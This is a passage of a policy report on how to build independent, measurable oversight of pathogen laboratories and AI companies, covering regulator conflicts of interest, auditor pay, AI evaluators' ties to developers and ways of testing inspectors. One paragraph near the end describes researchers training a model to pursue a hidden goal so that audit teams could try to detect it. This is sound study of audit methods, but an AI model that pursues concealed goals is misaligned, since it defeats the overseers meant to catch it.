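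Software could save a laboratory inspectorate a lot of staff time. Suppose that each inspector spends three of the 12 days on site, and that software halves the other nine by comparing inventories, checking training records and drafting the report. Each inspection would then take 7.5 days per person, and 14 or 15 inspectors could do the work of 23. The government could cut the jobs, or keep all 23 inspectors and have them visit every laboratory about every 15 months instead of every two years. The second choice is better if the inspectors use the time for work that software can't do, such as growing samples from a supposedly dead batch or staging a spill.

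Automation is less likely to shrink the payroll of AI evaluators, because the companies they examine are automating too. If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, evaluators who use AI to double their output are only keeping up.

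## Keeping overseers independent of those they oversee

An oversight body with enough staff and money can still go easy on the organisations it checks, even if nobody bribes or threatens it. There are four common reasons:

- The overseer also funds or promotes the activity, so a damaging finding embarrasses its own agency.
- The audited organisation pays the auditor and could hire a more lenient one next time.
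- People move between the two sides, and an inspector may hope to work for the company under inspection.
- The organisation can withdraw access after a critical report.

Removing one of these threats does not remove the others. NIH can read a report on a grant without the university's permission, but it chose to fund the work. METR takes no payment from AI companies but needs an invitation to enter their offices.

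### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both building up a civilian nuclear industry and keeping it safe. These goals often conflicted, because every safety problem the commission confirmed delayed nuclear power and made it more expensive. In the early 1970s, the commission held hearings on emergency cooling, which is meant to stop a reactor core from melting if it loses its water. Some government-funded researchers testified that managers had discouraged them from voicing doubts about emergency cooling.

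Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the promotional attitude from before the split still influenced the NRC. More recent critics make the opposite complaint, that a regulator judged only on safety has little reason to approve anything. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

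Separating a regulator from an industry's promoters does not protect it from the president. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hanson said he was fired without cause.

### Taking pathogen oversight away from research funders

NIH funds much of US research on pathogens, writes the biosafety rules and makes the final decision on risky proposals. In *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership*, a white paper from Texas A&M University, Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) argue that combining these roles creates real or apparent conflicts of interest. An official who rejects a project may have to overrule colleagues who admired the science. An official who finds that a funded experiment went wrong exposes a mistake by NIH as well as by the laboratory.

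Redfield and Moffit (2026), in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, want an independent body to make the final decision. Robert Redfield directed the CDC when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and both work with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They start from the disputed claim that the pandemic probably came from a laboratory experiment, but their proposal doesn't depend on it, because NIH's slow response to the mouse results from Wuhan would be reason enough to have someone outside the agency read the reports.

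The select agent program has a narrower conflict of interest. CDC and the Department of Agriculture run it, and both have laboratories that must follow its rules.

Four proposals would change these arrangements to very different degrees:

| Proposal | Main powers | Privately funded research | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency | Inspect laboratories, run the select agent program and oversee risky research | Covered | Proposal from October 2024 |
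| Texas A&M's bioresponsibility authority | Similar, with its own panel to review the riskiest experiments | Covered | White paper from January 2025 |
| Life Sciences Research Security Board | Binding decisions on federal funding for high-risk research | Not covered | Senate committee approved the bill 11–2; on the Senate calendar since September 2025 |
| Section 6 of the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | None of its own; the White House would assess current oversight and plan reforms | Within the assessment | Bill in committee |

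The National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency would have the widest reach. It would take over import permits for pathogens and the rules for shipping them, and it would oversee laboratory animal care and classified research. It would keep a national register of laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4, investigate accidents and run a hotline for whistleblowers. The agency could pay for research on making laboratories safer, but only if the research used less hazardous substitutes for dangerous pathogens. This restriction would keep the agency from sponsoring the work it regulates.

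Texas A&M's proposed authority would report directly to the president. Snyder and colleagues count at least eight existing programs in this field, with no one clearly in charge. The authority they propose would review every experiment with pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but leave reviews of less dangerous experiments to universities and overrule them only in extreme cases. A laboratory could appeal to a board that included outside experts. The authority would also look for unregistered laboratories by tracking sales of products with few uses outside this research, such as biosafety level 4 suits. A separate office would answer laboratories' questions, and anyone who followed its advice would have legal protection, which should encourage scientists to ask before they make a mistake.

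The Life Sciences Research Security Board has come closest to becoming law. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create the board, which could permit, pause or require changes to federally funded research, according to PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act*. Its decisions would bind NIH, whereas the central review body in the July 2026 policy can only recommend. Redfield and Moffit report that the bill also has strict rules on conflicts of interest from members' previous jobs. Like the two pending bills on DNA screening, the Senate bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

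Section 6 of the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which is best known for its rules on DNA suppliers, would give the White House 90 days to assess federal oversight of biology. The Act would not create an agency, but the results of the assessment could lead to a single central body. Evans and colleagues call the timetable ambitious but welcome the assessment, because governments have rarely evaluated existing rules, and some of those rules would not have prevented the incidents that prompted them. However, the assessment would not be binding, and the president could leave every program where it is.

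#### Cost, expertise and disruption

The board would receive $30 million a year until 2035, according to BillTrack50, or $300,000 per proposal if it reviewed 100 a year. An agency with inspectors would cost more, though existing programs moved into it would bring some of the money. Each additional hundred laboratories on the register would cost almost $5 million a year to oversee at the same intensity, based on the previous section's estimate of $47,000 per laboratory.

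Opponents can also argue that NIH and CDC are good at judging experiments because they work closely with scientists, and that a separate agency would gradually lose touch with them. Snyder and colleagues partly answer this objection by letting NIH and CDC keep writing the technical manuals. They also point out that Britain, Canada and Switzerland have more unified oversight and productive life sciences, which suggests that unified oversight need not stifle research, although these countries differ from the United States in many other ways.

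The strongest objection now to moving several programs into a new agency is disruption. Universities and NIH are still putting the July 2026 policy into effect, and the move would take up the time of the people doing that work.

The Federation of American Scientists thinks piecemeal reform has failed, partly because agencies notice only the problems their existing tools can address. It believes a well-designed agency could have introduced DNA screening in 18 months instead of two decades. That seems optimistic, because suppliers and customers would still have disagreed about what to screen and who should pay.

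Congress could start by moving only the final decision on risky grants, where the conflict of interest is greatest. This would leave laboratory inspections as they are while Congress decided whether a larger agency was worth creating.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

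Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for the new system, while the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The two-year experiment made four changes for the chosen plants:

1. Auditors were assigned to plants at random.
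2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. Engineers from independent technical colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutant at the same place.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also measured pollution independently at both groups of plants to check the usual audits. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when 59% actually did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

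Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more truthfully under the new system than for plants that hired them directly. This suggests that the false reports resulted from how auditors were paid and checked, and not just from a few dishonest people.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. If emissions followed a bell curve, a typical plant would have gone from being cleaner than 50% of plants under the old system to being cleaner than about 58% of them. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator was most likely to penalise extreme readings. Honest reports would have achieved much less if nobody had acted on them.

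Back-checking a fifth of the readings is a stronger deterrent than it may seem. An auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance that someone will repeat at least one of them:

chance of at least one back-check = 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

The experiment tested the four changes largely as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement. A government that copied random assignment but kept low fees and dropped the back-checks might get much weaker results. Smoke is also easier to measure twice than an AI company's safety culture. An AI auditor's work would be easier to back-check if it included more steps that others could repeat, such as testing a model or counting unmonitored tools.

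### An auditor for the auditors

American companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon afterwards. In 2002 Congress required companies to have independent directors oversee their auditors, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditing firms.

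The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Most of its budget comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so auditors cannot reduce its income by refusing to pay. Only two of its five members may be accountants.

Its inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and most others at least once every three years. They pick some audits that look risky and others at random. They read the auditors' working papers on the most difficult parts and question the team, but do not redo the whole audit. If the auditors approved the value of a company's loans, for example, the inspectors ask what evidence the auditors had and whether it was enough.

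| Audits in which inspectors found that the auditor lacked enough evidence | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms inspected | 46% | 39% |
| US practices of the four largest firms | 26% | 20% |

An auditor can reach the right conclusion on too little evidence, so these rates don't mean that 39% of companies published false accounts in 2024. The rates also overstate the problem in ordinary audits, because inspectors look for risky ones. They are still surprisingly high for a profession that has had inspectors for two decades. Without an inspector, investors would have had only the auditors' signatures to judge the audits by.

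The PCAOB publishes its findings about individual audits without naming the clients. It keeps criticism of a firm's general quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. That gives firms a good reason to act quickly, but investors may never learn which firm had weak controls.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has had independence problems of its own. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. One source still worked at the PCAOB and was looking for a job at KPMG. The firm used the lists to improve its files before the inspectors arrived. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case.

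The PCAOB's future is also less secure than its legal powers suggest. In 2025 House Republicans tried to use the budget bill to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the final law did not include the provision. The SEC has since replaced the chair and most of the board, and the PCAOB began 2026 with a smaller budget.

A similar body for AI could select a few audits a year, read the evaluators' notes and unredacted evidence, and repeat some of their tests. METR's study of Anthropic's research took about 140 staff-days, so repeating a fifth of it would take about 28. There are so few AI auditors that the body could start small. It would need a legal right to see the evidence, because otherwise an AI company could refuse to let it check an audit that had gone in the company's favour.

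### AI evaluators and their ties to companies

Public AI testers can also have conflicting duties. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. The EU AI Office regulates AI companies but also has units that support European AI. Both arrangements are less troubling than NIH's, because these testers don't choose which models companies build. But an official could still find it awkward to publish a damaging result about a company while the same department is helping that company sell abroad.

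Private evaluators depend on companies more directly:

| Evaluator | Money from companies it assesses | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but it accepts free use of their models | Social ties to their staff; needs their permission |
| Apollo Research | Market rates for its work | Needs their permission |
| Accenture | Anthropic pays for the evaluation | Large customer and business partner of Anthropic |

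#### METR

Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence tests that apply to financial auditors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest.

Another objection is that an overseer may be too small for the job. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubts that so few people could even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone restrain the company.

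The essay also disputes METR's financial independence. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts credits for using their models (tokens), which could be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme that had received money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected Coefficient Giving's money to reach METR, but concedes there is no proof.

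METR answers some of this on its website. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier companies. Its donors include several large foundations and the UK's AISI, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU AI Office. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, as it stated at the top of the results.

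METR has not always presented itself as an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability", and described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. The comparison with a bank examiner came from Anthropic. But METR's role has grown since then, so it now needs stronger safeguards than a group that only developed tests.

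The criticism is weakest on the funding link through Coefficient Giving, because METR has many other donors and Gyges cannot show that anyone attached conditions. The tokens matter more because METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that took offence could disrupt much more than one assessment. A right to free access would largely solve this problem, at least for testing. The EU's code of practice already calls for companies whose models could pose systemic risk to give outside evaluators such access, according to Fortune (2026).

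Social ties are the hardest problem. Disclosing a friendship doesn't make it easier to criticise the friend. METR has criticised Anthropic publicly, so its staff can do so, but no one can count the times they might have softened their wording. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI. Critics of that movement may suspect an evaluator of exaggerating the dangers, while Gyges worries that METR will be too kind to Anthropic.

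#### Accenture and Apollo Research

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up AI evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Anthropic announced the payment while saying that pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic says it is paying directly because neither kind of funding exists yet.

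In October Anthropic said that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company it assesses and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could survive without Anthropic's money, since even $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. But that doesn't make the people doing the work independent, because Accenture's subsidiary Faculty may rely on the contract much more than Accenture does, and Accenture sells AI projects that a serious finding against Claude could disrupt.

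Accenture does have some advantages. It can hire far more people than METR, and it knows how large businesses use AI. An evaluator with many clients may also find it easier to lose one than a small nonprofit would to lose access to a leading laboratory.

Apollo Research charges the companies it evaluates. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends this as fair pay for skilled work until better funding arrangements exist. Apollo does not accept fees that depend on the result, or separate grants and investments from companies it expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules are sensible, but evaluators may still favor a company that decides whether to hire them again. Gujarat's auditors had that incentive without any written promise of payment for a good result.

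#### Job offers and former employers

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, includes a question about whether evaluators currently work for the company they are assessing or for its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the question misses people who have just left the company or hope to join it. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, yet the correct answer to the question was still "no". In another case, a researcher left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a report that covered OpenAI.

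METR disclosed the job talks in its November report, so readers could take them into account. Nothing here shows that the evaluator changed a finding. But a company would normally keep someone in that position off the assessment, and US federal employees must stay out of decisions that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job.

Bak-Coleman also found that AEF-1 does not forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although the evaluator must disclose any shares a competitor owns. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses models for OpenAI. Nobody has shown that Anthropic influences Goodfire's work, but OpenAI might reasonably hesitate to show Goodfire its most valuable secrets.

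### Levies, assigned auditors, cooling-off periods and legal access

| Remedy | What it would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | Companies pay into a common fund, not to their own auditor | The fund's managers gain a lot of influence |
| Assigned auditors | Someone other than the company chooses | There are few qualified evaluators |
| Cooling-off period | Staff must wait before changing sides | Makes hiring harder; doesn't affect friendships |
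| Access by law | A company can't exclude an auditor for criticising it | Needs legislation |

Concern about who pays auditors predates embedded evaluation. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, reported warnings that companies could capture the auditors they hire. It favoured more federal support for independent audits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a separately managed fund with published criteria for evaluators seeking money. Separate management would also reduce the legal risk of competitors pooling their resources.

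A levy does little good if each company still chooses its own evaluator, because evaluators would still compete to please it. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund AI evaluators and help assign them to audits. Purely random assignment could send a cybersecurity team to study biological risks, so the clearinghouse would have to draw from evaluators with the right skills. The company could object to a conflict of interest, such as a competitor's investment, but not to an evaluator's earlier criticism. Evaluators could keep an assignment for two or three years so they don't spend most of their time learning how a company works.

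Cooling-off periods need more care in AI than in banking. US law bars a bank's senior examiners from taking a job with that bank for a year after they leave the government. Anthropic could promise not to hire its own evaluators for a year, which would do it little harm. A long wait before former employees of an AI company could evaluate it would do more damage. Bak-Coleman cites the journal *PNAS*, which asks researchers to disclose interests from the previous 48 months. If AI evaluators had to stay away from a company for that long, they could not assess any company they had worked for since a few days after ChatGPT's release. Requiring evaluators to disclose four years of interests, but barring them from assessing a former employer for only one year, would keep more of the scarce experts available.

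Giving evaluators a legal right of access would be the most valuable change, because evaluators whom a developer can send away have a reason to soften their findings, even if someone else pays them. A legislature could require the largest developers to admit an assigned auditor, and could allow only a public body to end the assignment early.

Until such a law exists, AI companies could adopt a rule from financial auditing. An American listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. If Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do the same for their evaluators, they could still remove one they disliked, but they would have to make the removal and any recent disagreements public within days.

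## Measuring whether oversight works

An overseer can be independent, expert and busy without making anyone safer. Legislators and donors who ask what their money has achieved usually get a count of inspections, because inspections are easy to count. They could also ask how many faults the inspectors found, how many of those someone fixed, and how much harm the work prevented. Each figure can mislead:

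| Measure | Example from the Federal Select Agent Program | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 196 inspections in 2024 | A short visit counts as much as a long one |
| Detection | 3,447 departures from the rules in 2019–2023 | A low number can mean safe laboratories or careless inspectors |
| Correction | One laboratory still on a corrective plan after four years | A new document can close a finding while staff carry on as before |
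| Outcome | 83 releases at registered laboratories in 2024 | The count depends on people reporting their own accidents |

Activity measures, such as the number of inspections, are the easiest to inflate. Select agent inspections range from a one-day visit by one or two people to a couple of weeks with up to ten, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017). A program under pressure to raise its inspection count could visit more small laboratories and put off the large ones.

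Recorded harm can rise because oversight is working. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that reported injury rates at very large American factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, just after the government fined a few such plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Presumably the factories were recording more of their injuries rather than becoming twice as dangerous.

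Recorded harm can also fall without any help from inspectors. They often visit a workplace after a serious accident, but injuries there would usually fall even without a visit, because two unusually bad years in a row are rare.

### New York City's single violation

New York City's law on hiring software shows that a low count of faults can mean little. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to make hiring or promotion decisions have had to have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

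The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law and called it "ineffective". The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If all 17 were real, the city had caught about 6% of them. The true share may be higher, since nobody has confirmed the 17 and the city says it sees no evidence of widespread violations. But city staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so the city had little basis for judging how common violations were.

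The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. State auditors tested this by posing as complainants on the public hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Staff told one caller to complain to the employer in question, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt's consultancy sells audits under this law, so it gains from stricter enforcement. The test calls are still good evidence that the small number of complaints was a poor measure of how employers behaved.

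The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to find violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. It cited a lack of resources. The official count of violations could therefore stay low even if many employers broke the law.

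Even the state auditors probably saw the better-behaved employers, because all 32 companies they examined had published an audit. *Null Compliance* (2024), an academic study of the law, checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. A missing audit isn't necessarily a violation, since the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. An employer that gives an interview slightly more weight than the software may be exempt, and the city cannot tell from outside. The study warns policymakers about how much discretion to give the organisations they regulate.

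### GAO's five criteria

If outcomes are hard to measure, a reviewer can at least ask whether an oversight body is equipped to do its job. GAO uses five criteria for this in fields where accidents are unlikely but could do great damage. It had applied them to nuclear safety and to oil and gas before it assessed the select agent program in 2017.

| Criterion | What GAO looks for | Select agent program in 2017 | Later change |
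|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separation from the organisations it oversees | Both parent agencies owned registered laboratories | Firmer rules on who inspects whom; an outside review in 2019 |
| Ability to perform reviews | Access, and the knowledge to check compliance | Full access, but visits might miss the greatest risks | Risk scores help decide whom to visit |
| Technical expertise | Enough qualified staff | Vacancies, late reports and gaps in training | Joint courses for new and experienced inspectors |
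| Transparency | Key information for the people most affected | Little detail on incidents or violations | Agreement to share common faults, equipment failures and good practice |
| Enforcement authority | Clear and sufficient power to compel compliance | Power to act, but inconsistent use of it | A guide to how severe each violation is |

The independence problem was partly due to carelessness. CDC and the Department of Agriculture had agreed not to lead inspections of their own laboratories. But Agriculture inspectors led at least three inspections of their department's laboratories in 2015, after the agreement had made CDC responsible for leading them. Officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change.

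Experts also doubted whether inspectors spent their time well. Inspectors counted vials to prevent theft, but a thief could take a little material from a vial and grow more, leaving the count unchanged. Some laboratories complained that inspectors checked whether a "Rob" in the records matched a registered "Robert". The program did not verify that laboratories' procedures worked, and considered this the laboratories' responsibility. As agriculture officials said, inspectors could check a lock more easily than they could judge whether people worked safely. But the program had received no reports of theft since 2003, and the serious incidents of 2014 and 2015 were failures of safety.

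Staffing was another weakness. In August 2017, CDC had 51 inspector posts, seven of them vacant, and the Department of Agriculture had 11. In 2016, CDC took between 4 and 224 business days to issue inspection reports, and 27% missed the 30-day target. One laboratory lost a grant because the program took more than a year to approve a change to its registration. The program's budget was about $26.5 million in the 2016 fiscal year, or $96,000 for each of its 276 laboratories. That is about twice the $47,000 per laboratory estimated earlier for a hypothetical inspectorate of 43 people, so a planner should treat the lower figure as a minimum.

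The program used its enforcement powers unevenly. Between 2003 and 2016 it suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of which belonged to a federal laboratory, and no federal laboratory had ever been fined. The health department's inspector general argued that such a fine would only move money within the government, and that corrective plans worked better.

The two halves of the program measured success differently, so nobody could combine their figures into a result for the whole program. CDC tracked infections among laboratory workers and how promptly it issued reports. The Department of Agriculture tracked thefts, losses and releases, and how it processed changes to registrations.

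#### Eleven recommendations closed

GAO has since closed all 11 of its recommendations as implemented. The program deserves credit for those corrections, but they do not establish that laboratories became safer. GAO had asked the program to identify which laboratory activities carry the highest risks. The program responded by scoring whole laboratories on their size, the agents they hold and their past violations. Those scores may help inspectors choose which laboratory to visit, but not which activity to examine there.

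All five criteria concern what a body can do. Dugway's inspectors could enter the site and suspend its work, but they never tested whether the spores were dead. The criteria are more useful for finding out why a body might fail. Among the AI bodies, AISI lacks enforcement authority, while the EU AI Office has it but is short of evaluators.

### Trials of inspection

To find out whether inspections prevent harm, researchers need to know what would have happened without them. If a regulator chooses which sites to inspect by lottery, researchers can estimate this by comparing the inspected sites with similar ones that were left alone.

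Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In *Science*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that inspectors had not visited. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, because an inspection can change how carefully a firm fills in its injury log. Injuries fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at inspected firms relative to the others. The improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

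The regulator chose firms to inspect at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew them from. They instead picked comparison firms of similar size in the same industry and region. Because the comparison group was not random, a US Department of Labor review rated the study's causal evidence "moderate".

A federal program provided a stronger test by using a lottery between 2001 and 2010 to choose which of 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that, in the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, serious injuries fell by about 4% at the workplaces inspectors visited, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

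Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) later estimated a larger effect from the federal lottery, with each inspection leading to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Part of the gap probably comes from how the paper treated the comparison group, since inspectors visited about a quarter of those workplaces within three years. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, so each injury avoided cost it between $1,400 and $4,300, which looks like good value even at the top of that range.

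In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India that doubled the inspection rate for some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. These factories complied with pollution limits only slightly more often.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | 409 inspected Californian firms and 409 similar ones | 9.4% fewer injuries (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) |
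| Arnold Ventures | Federal lottery, analysis planned in advance | 4% fewer serious injuries where inspectors visited |
| Johnson and colleagues | Federal lottery, later analysis | 9% fewer serious injuries |
| Duflo and colleagues | Indian factories with double and normal inspection rates | Slightly better compliance |

#### Why the results differ

The extra visits in India were random, and they found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself, because it already visited the plants it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year. Half of all plants had less than one visit a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In California, the lottery covered only dangerous industries, and the comparison firms had gone at least two years without an inspection, so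 a visit increased oversight more than it did in India.

The employers' incentives probably mattered too. A firm that prevents injuries saves on insurance and lost work, whereas a factory that runs its pollution filters pays for the electricity and gets little in return.

Both the American and Indian evidence supports sending inspectors where they expect the most trouble. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the federal program could have prevented up to twice as many injuries this way. But an inspectorate that chooses every visit by expected risk will learn little about the sites it considers safe, and the Indian regulator's information about pollution was poor. As a compromise, an inspectorate that makes 115 visits a year could sensibly choose 92 by risk and 23 at random. If the random visits found nearly as many serious faults per visit, the risk scores would be of little use.

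#### How far the trials transfer

The American trials show that officials with legal powers can reduce common injuries by visiting workplaces. This is encouraging for laboratory inspection, which also deals with needlesticks, spills and protective clothing. The trials are much weaker evidence that inspection can prevent a pandemic. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, and an independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe. Similarly, a laboratory where cuts and falls are rare could still send out live anthrax by mistake.

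The results are even harder to apply to AI companies because most AI evaluators cannot fine a company or order a correction. There are also too few leading companies for a useful lottery, but researchers could randomise within a company. For example, evaluators could review a random half of its high-risk experiments before they start, and researchers could compare how often each half breaks the safety rules.

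Levine points out that the trials also do not measure how the threat of an inspection deters firms that inspectors never visit, so they may understate the value of having an inspectorate.

### The arithmetic of rare accidents

Suppose the 230 laboratories registered in 2024 go a whole year without a serious accident. That gives 230 site-years of experience. To find the highest yearly accident rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we ask which rate would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

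(1 − *p*)^230 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1.3%

If no accidents have occurred, dividing 3 by the number of site-years gives an approximate upper limit on the annual accident rate. At a rate of 1.3%, the 230 laboratories would have about three accidents in an average year, so a year without one could be luck. Ten years without an accident would lower the limit to 0.13%, or about one accident every three years across all the laboratories.

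When there are only a few companies, a clean record is very weak evidence that oversight works. Six AI companies could all go a year without a serious incident even if each had a 39% chance of one every year.

Detecting an improvement takes longer still. Suppose a reform halves the accident rate from 1 to 0.5 per 100 site-years. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, we need:

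site-years in each period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 + 0.005) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

Other standard approximations give about 4,600. With 230 laboratories, either figure requires about 20 years of records before the reform and another 20 after it. Over that time the science, the staff and probably the rules would have changed for reasons unrelated to the reform.

The effect of oversight can be detected sooner when incidents are more common. Registered laboratories reported 83 releases in 2024, or 36 per 100 site-years. By the same formula, we could detect a halving of that rate with about 130 site-years of records, or seven months, both before and after a change in oversight. Detecting a 10% fall, which is close to the effect of inspections in California, would take about 18 years of records both before and after. These figures also assume that releases are unrelated and that people report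 them equally well throughout.

Bans and pledges are also hard to judge by outcomes. If ten years passed without an engineered pandemic, the reason could be a successful ban on risky experiments, good inspection, or something unrelated to either. A body with staff can at least collect other evidence in the meantime.

### Better measures

#### Planted faults

An overseer can learn how much its inspectors miss by hiding faults for them to find. Suppose a manager arranges 20 faults at cooperating laboratories, such as an expired certificate or a missing vial, and inspectors find 14. Their detection rate is 70%, though with so few faults the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If they also found 35 real faults, there were probably about 50 in total:

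estimated real faults = faults found ÷ detection rate = 35 ÷ 0.7 = 50

The estimate will be too low if the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones, so the people who plant them should copy faults that inspectors have missed before.

AI auditors can also be tested on a problem planted in advance. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. One exercise can't establish a detection rate, but the result supports evaluators who ask for more access.

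#### Back-checks

State auditors found the 17 potential problems in New York, none of them planted, by repeating the city's work. GAO did something similar in 2008 when it assessed perimeter security at the country's five maximum-containment laboratories, all of which CDC already regulated. Two of the five lacked most of the security features GAO looked for.

Two independent inspections also provide an estimate of what both missed. Suppose one inspector finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists:

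estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different faults, so about five remain. Five is probably an underestimate, because some faults are hard for anyone to see.

Overseers can arrange checks of their own work. GAO and other audit organisations undergo an outside review at least every three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses its reactor inspections every year, including how objective and independent its inspectors are, and its staff report the results to the commissioners.

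#### Near misses

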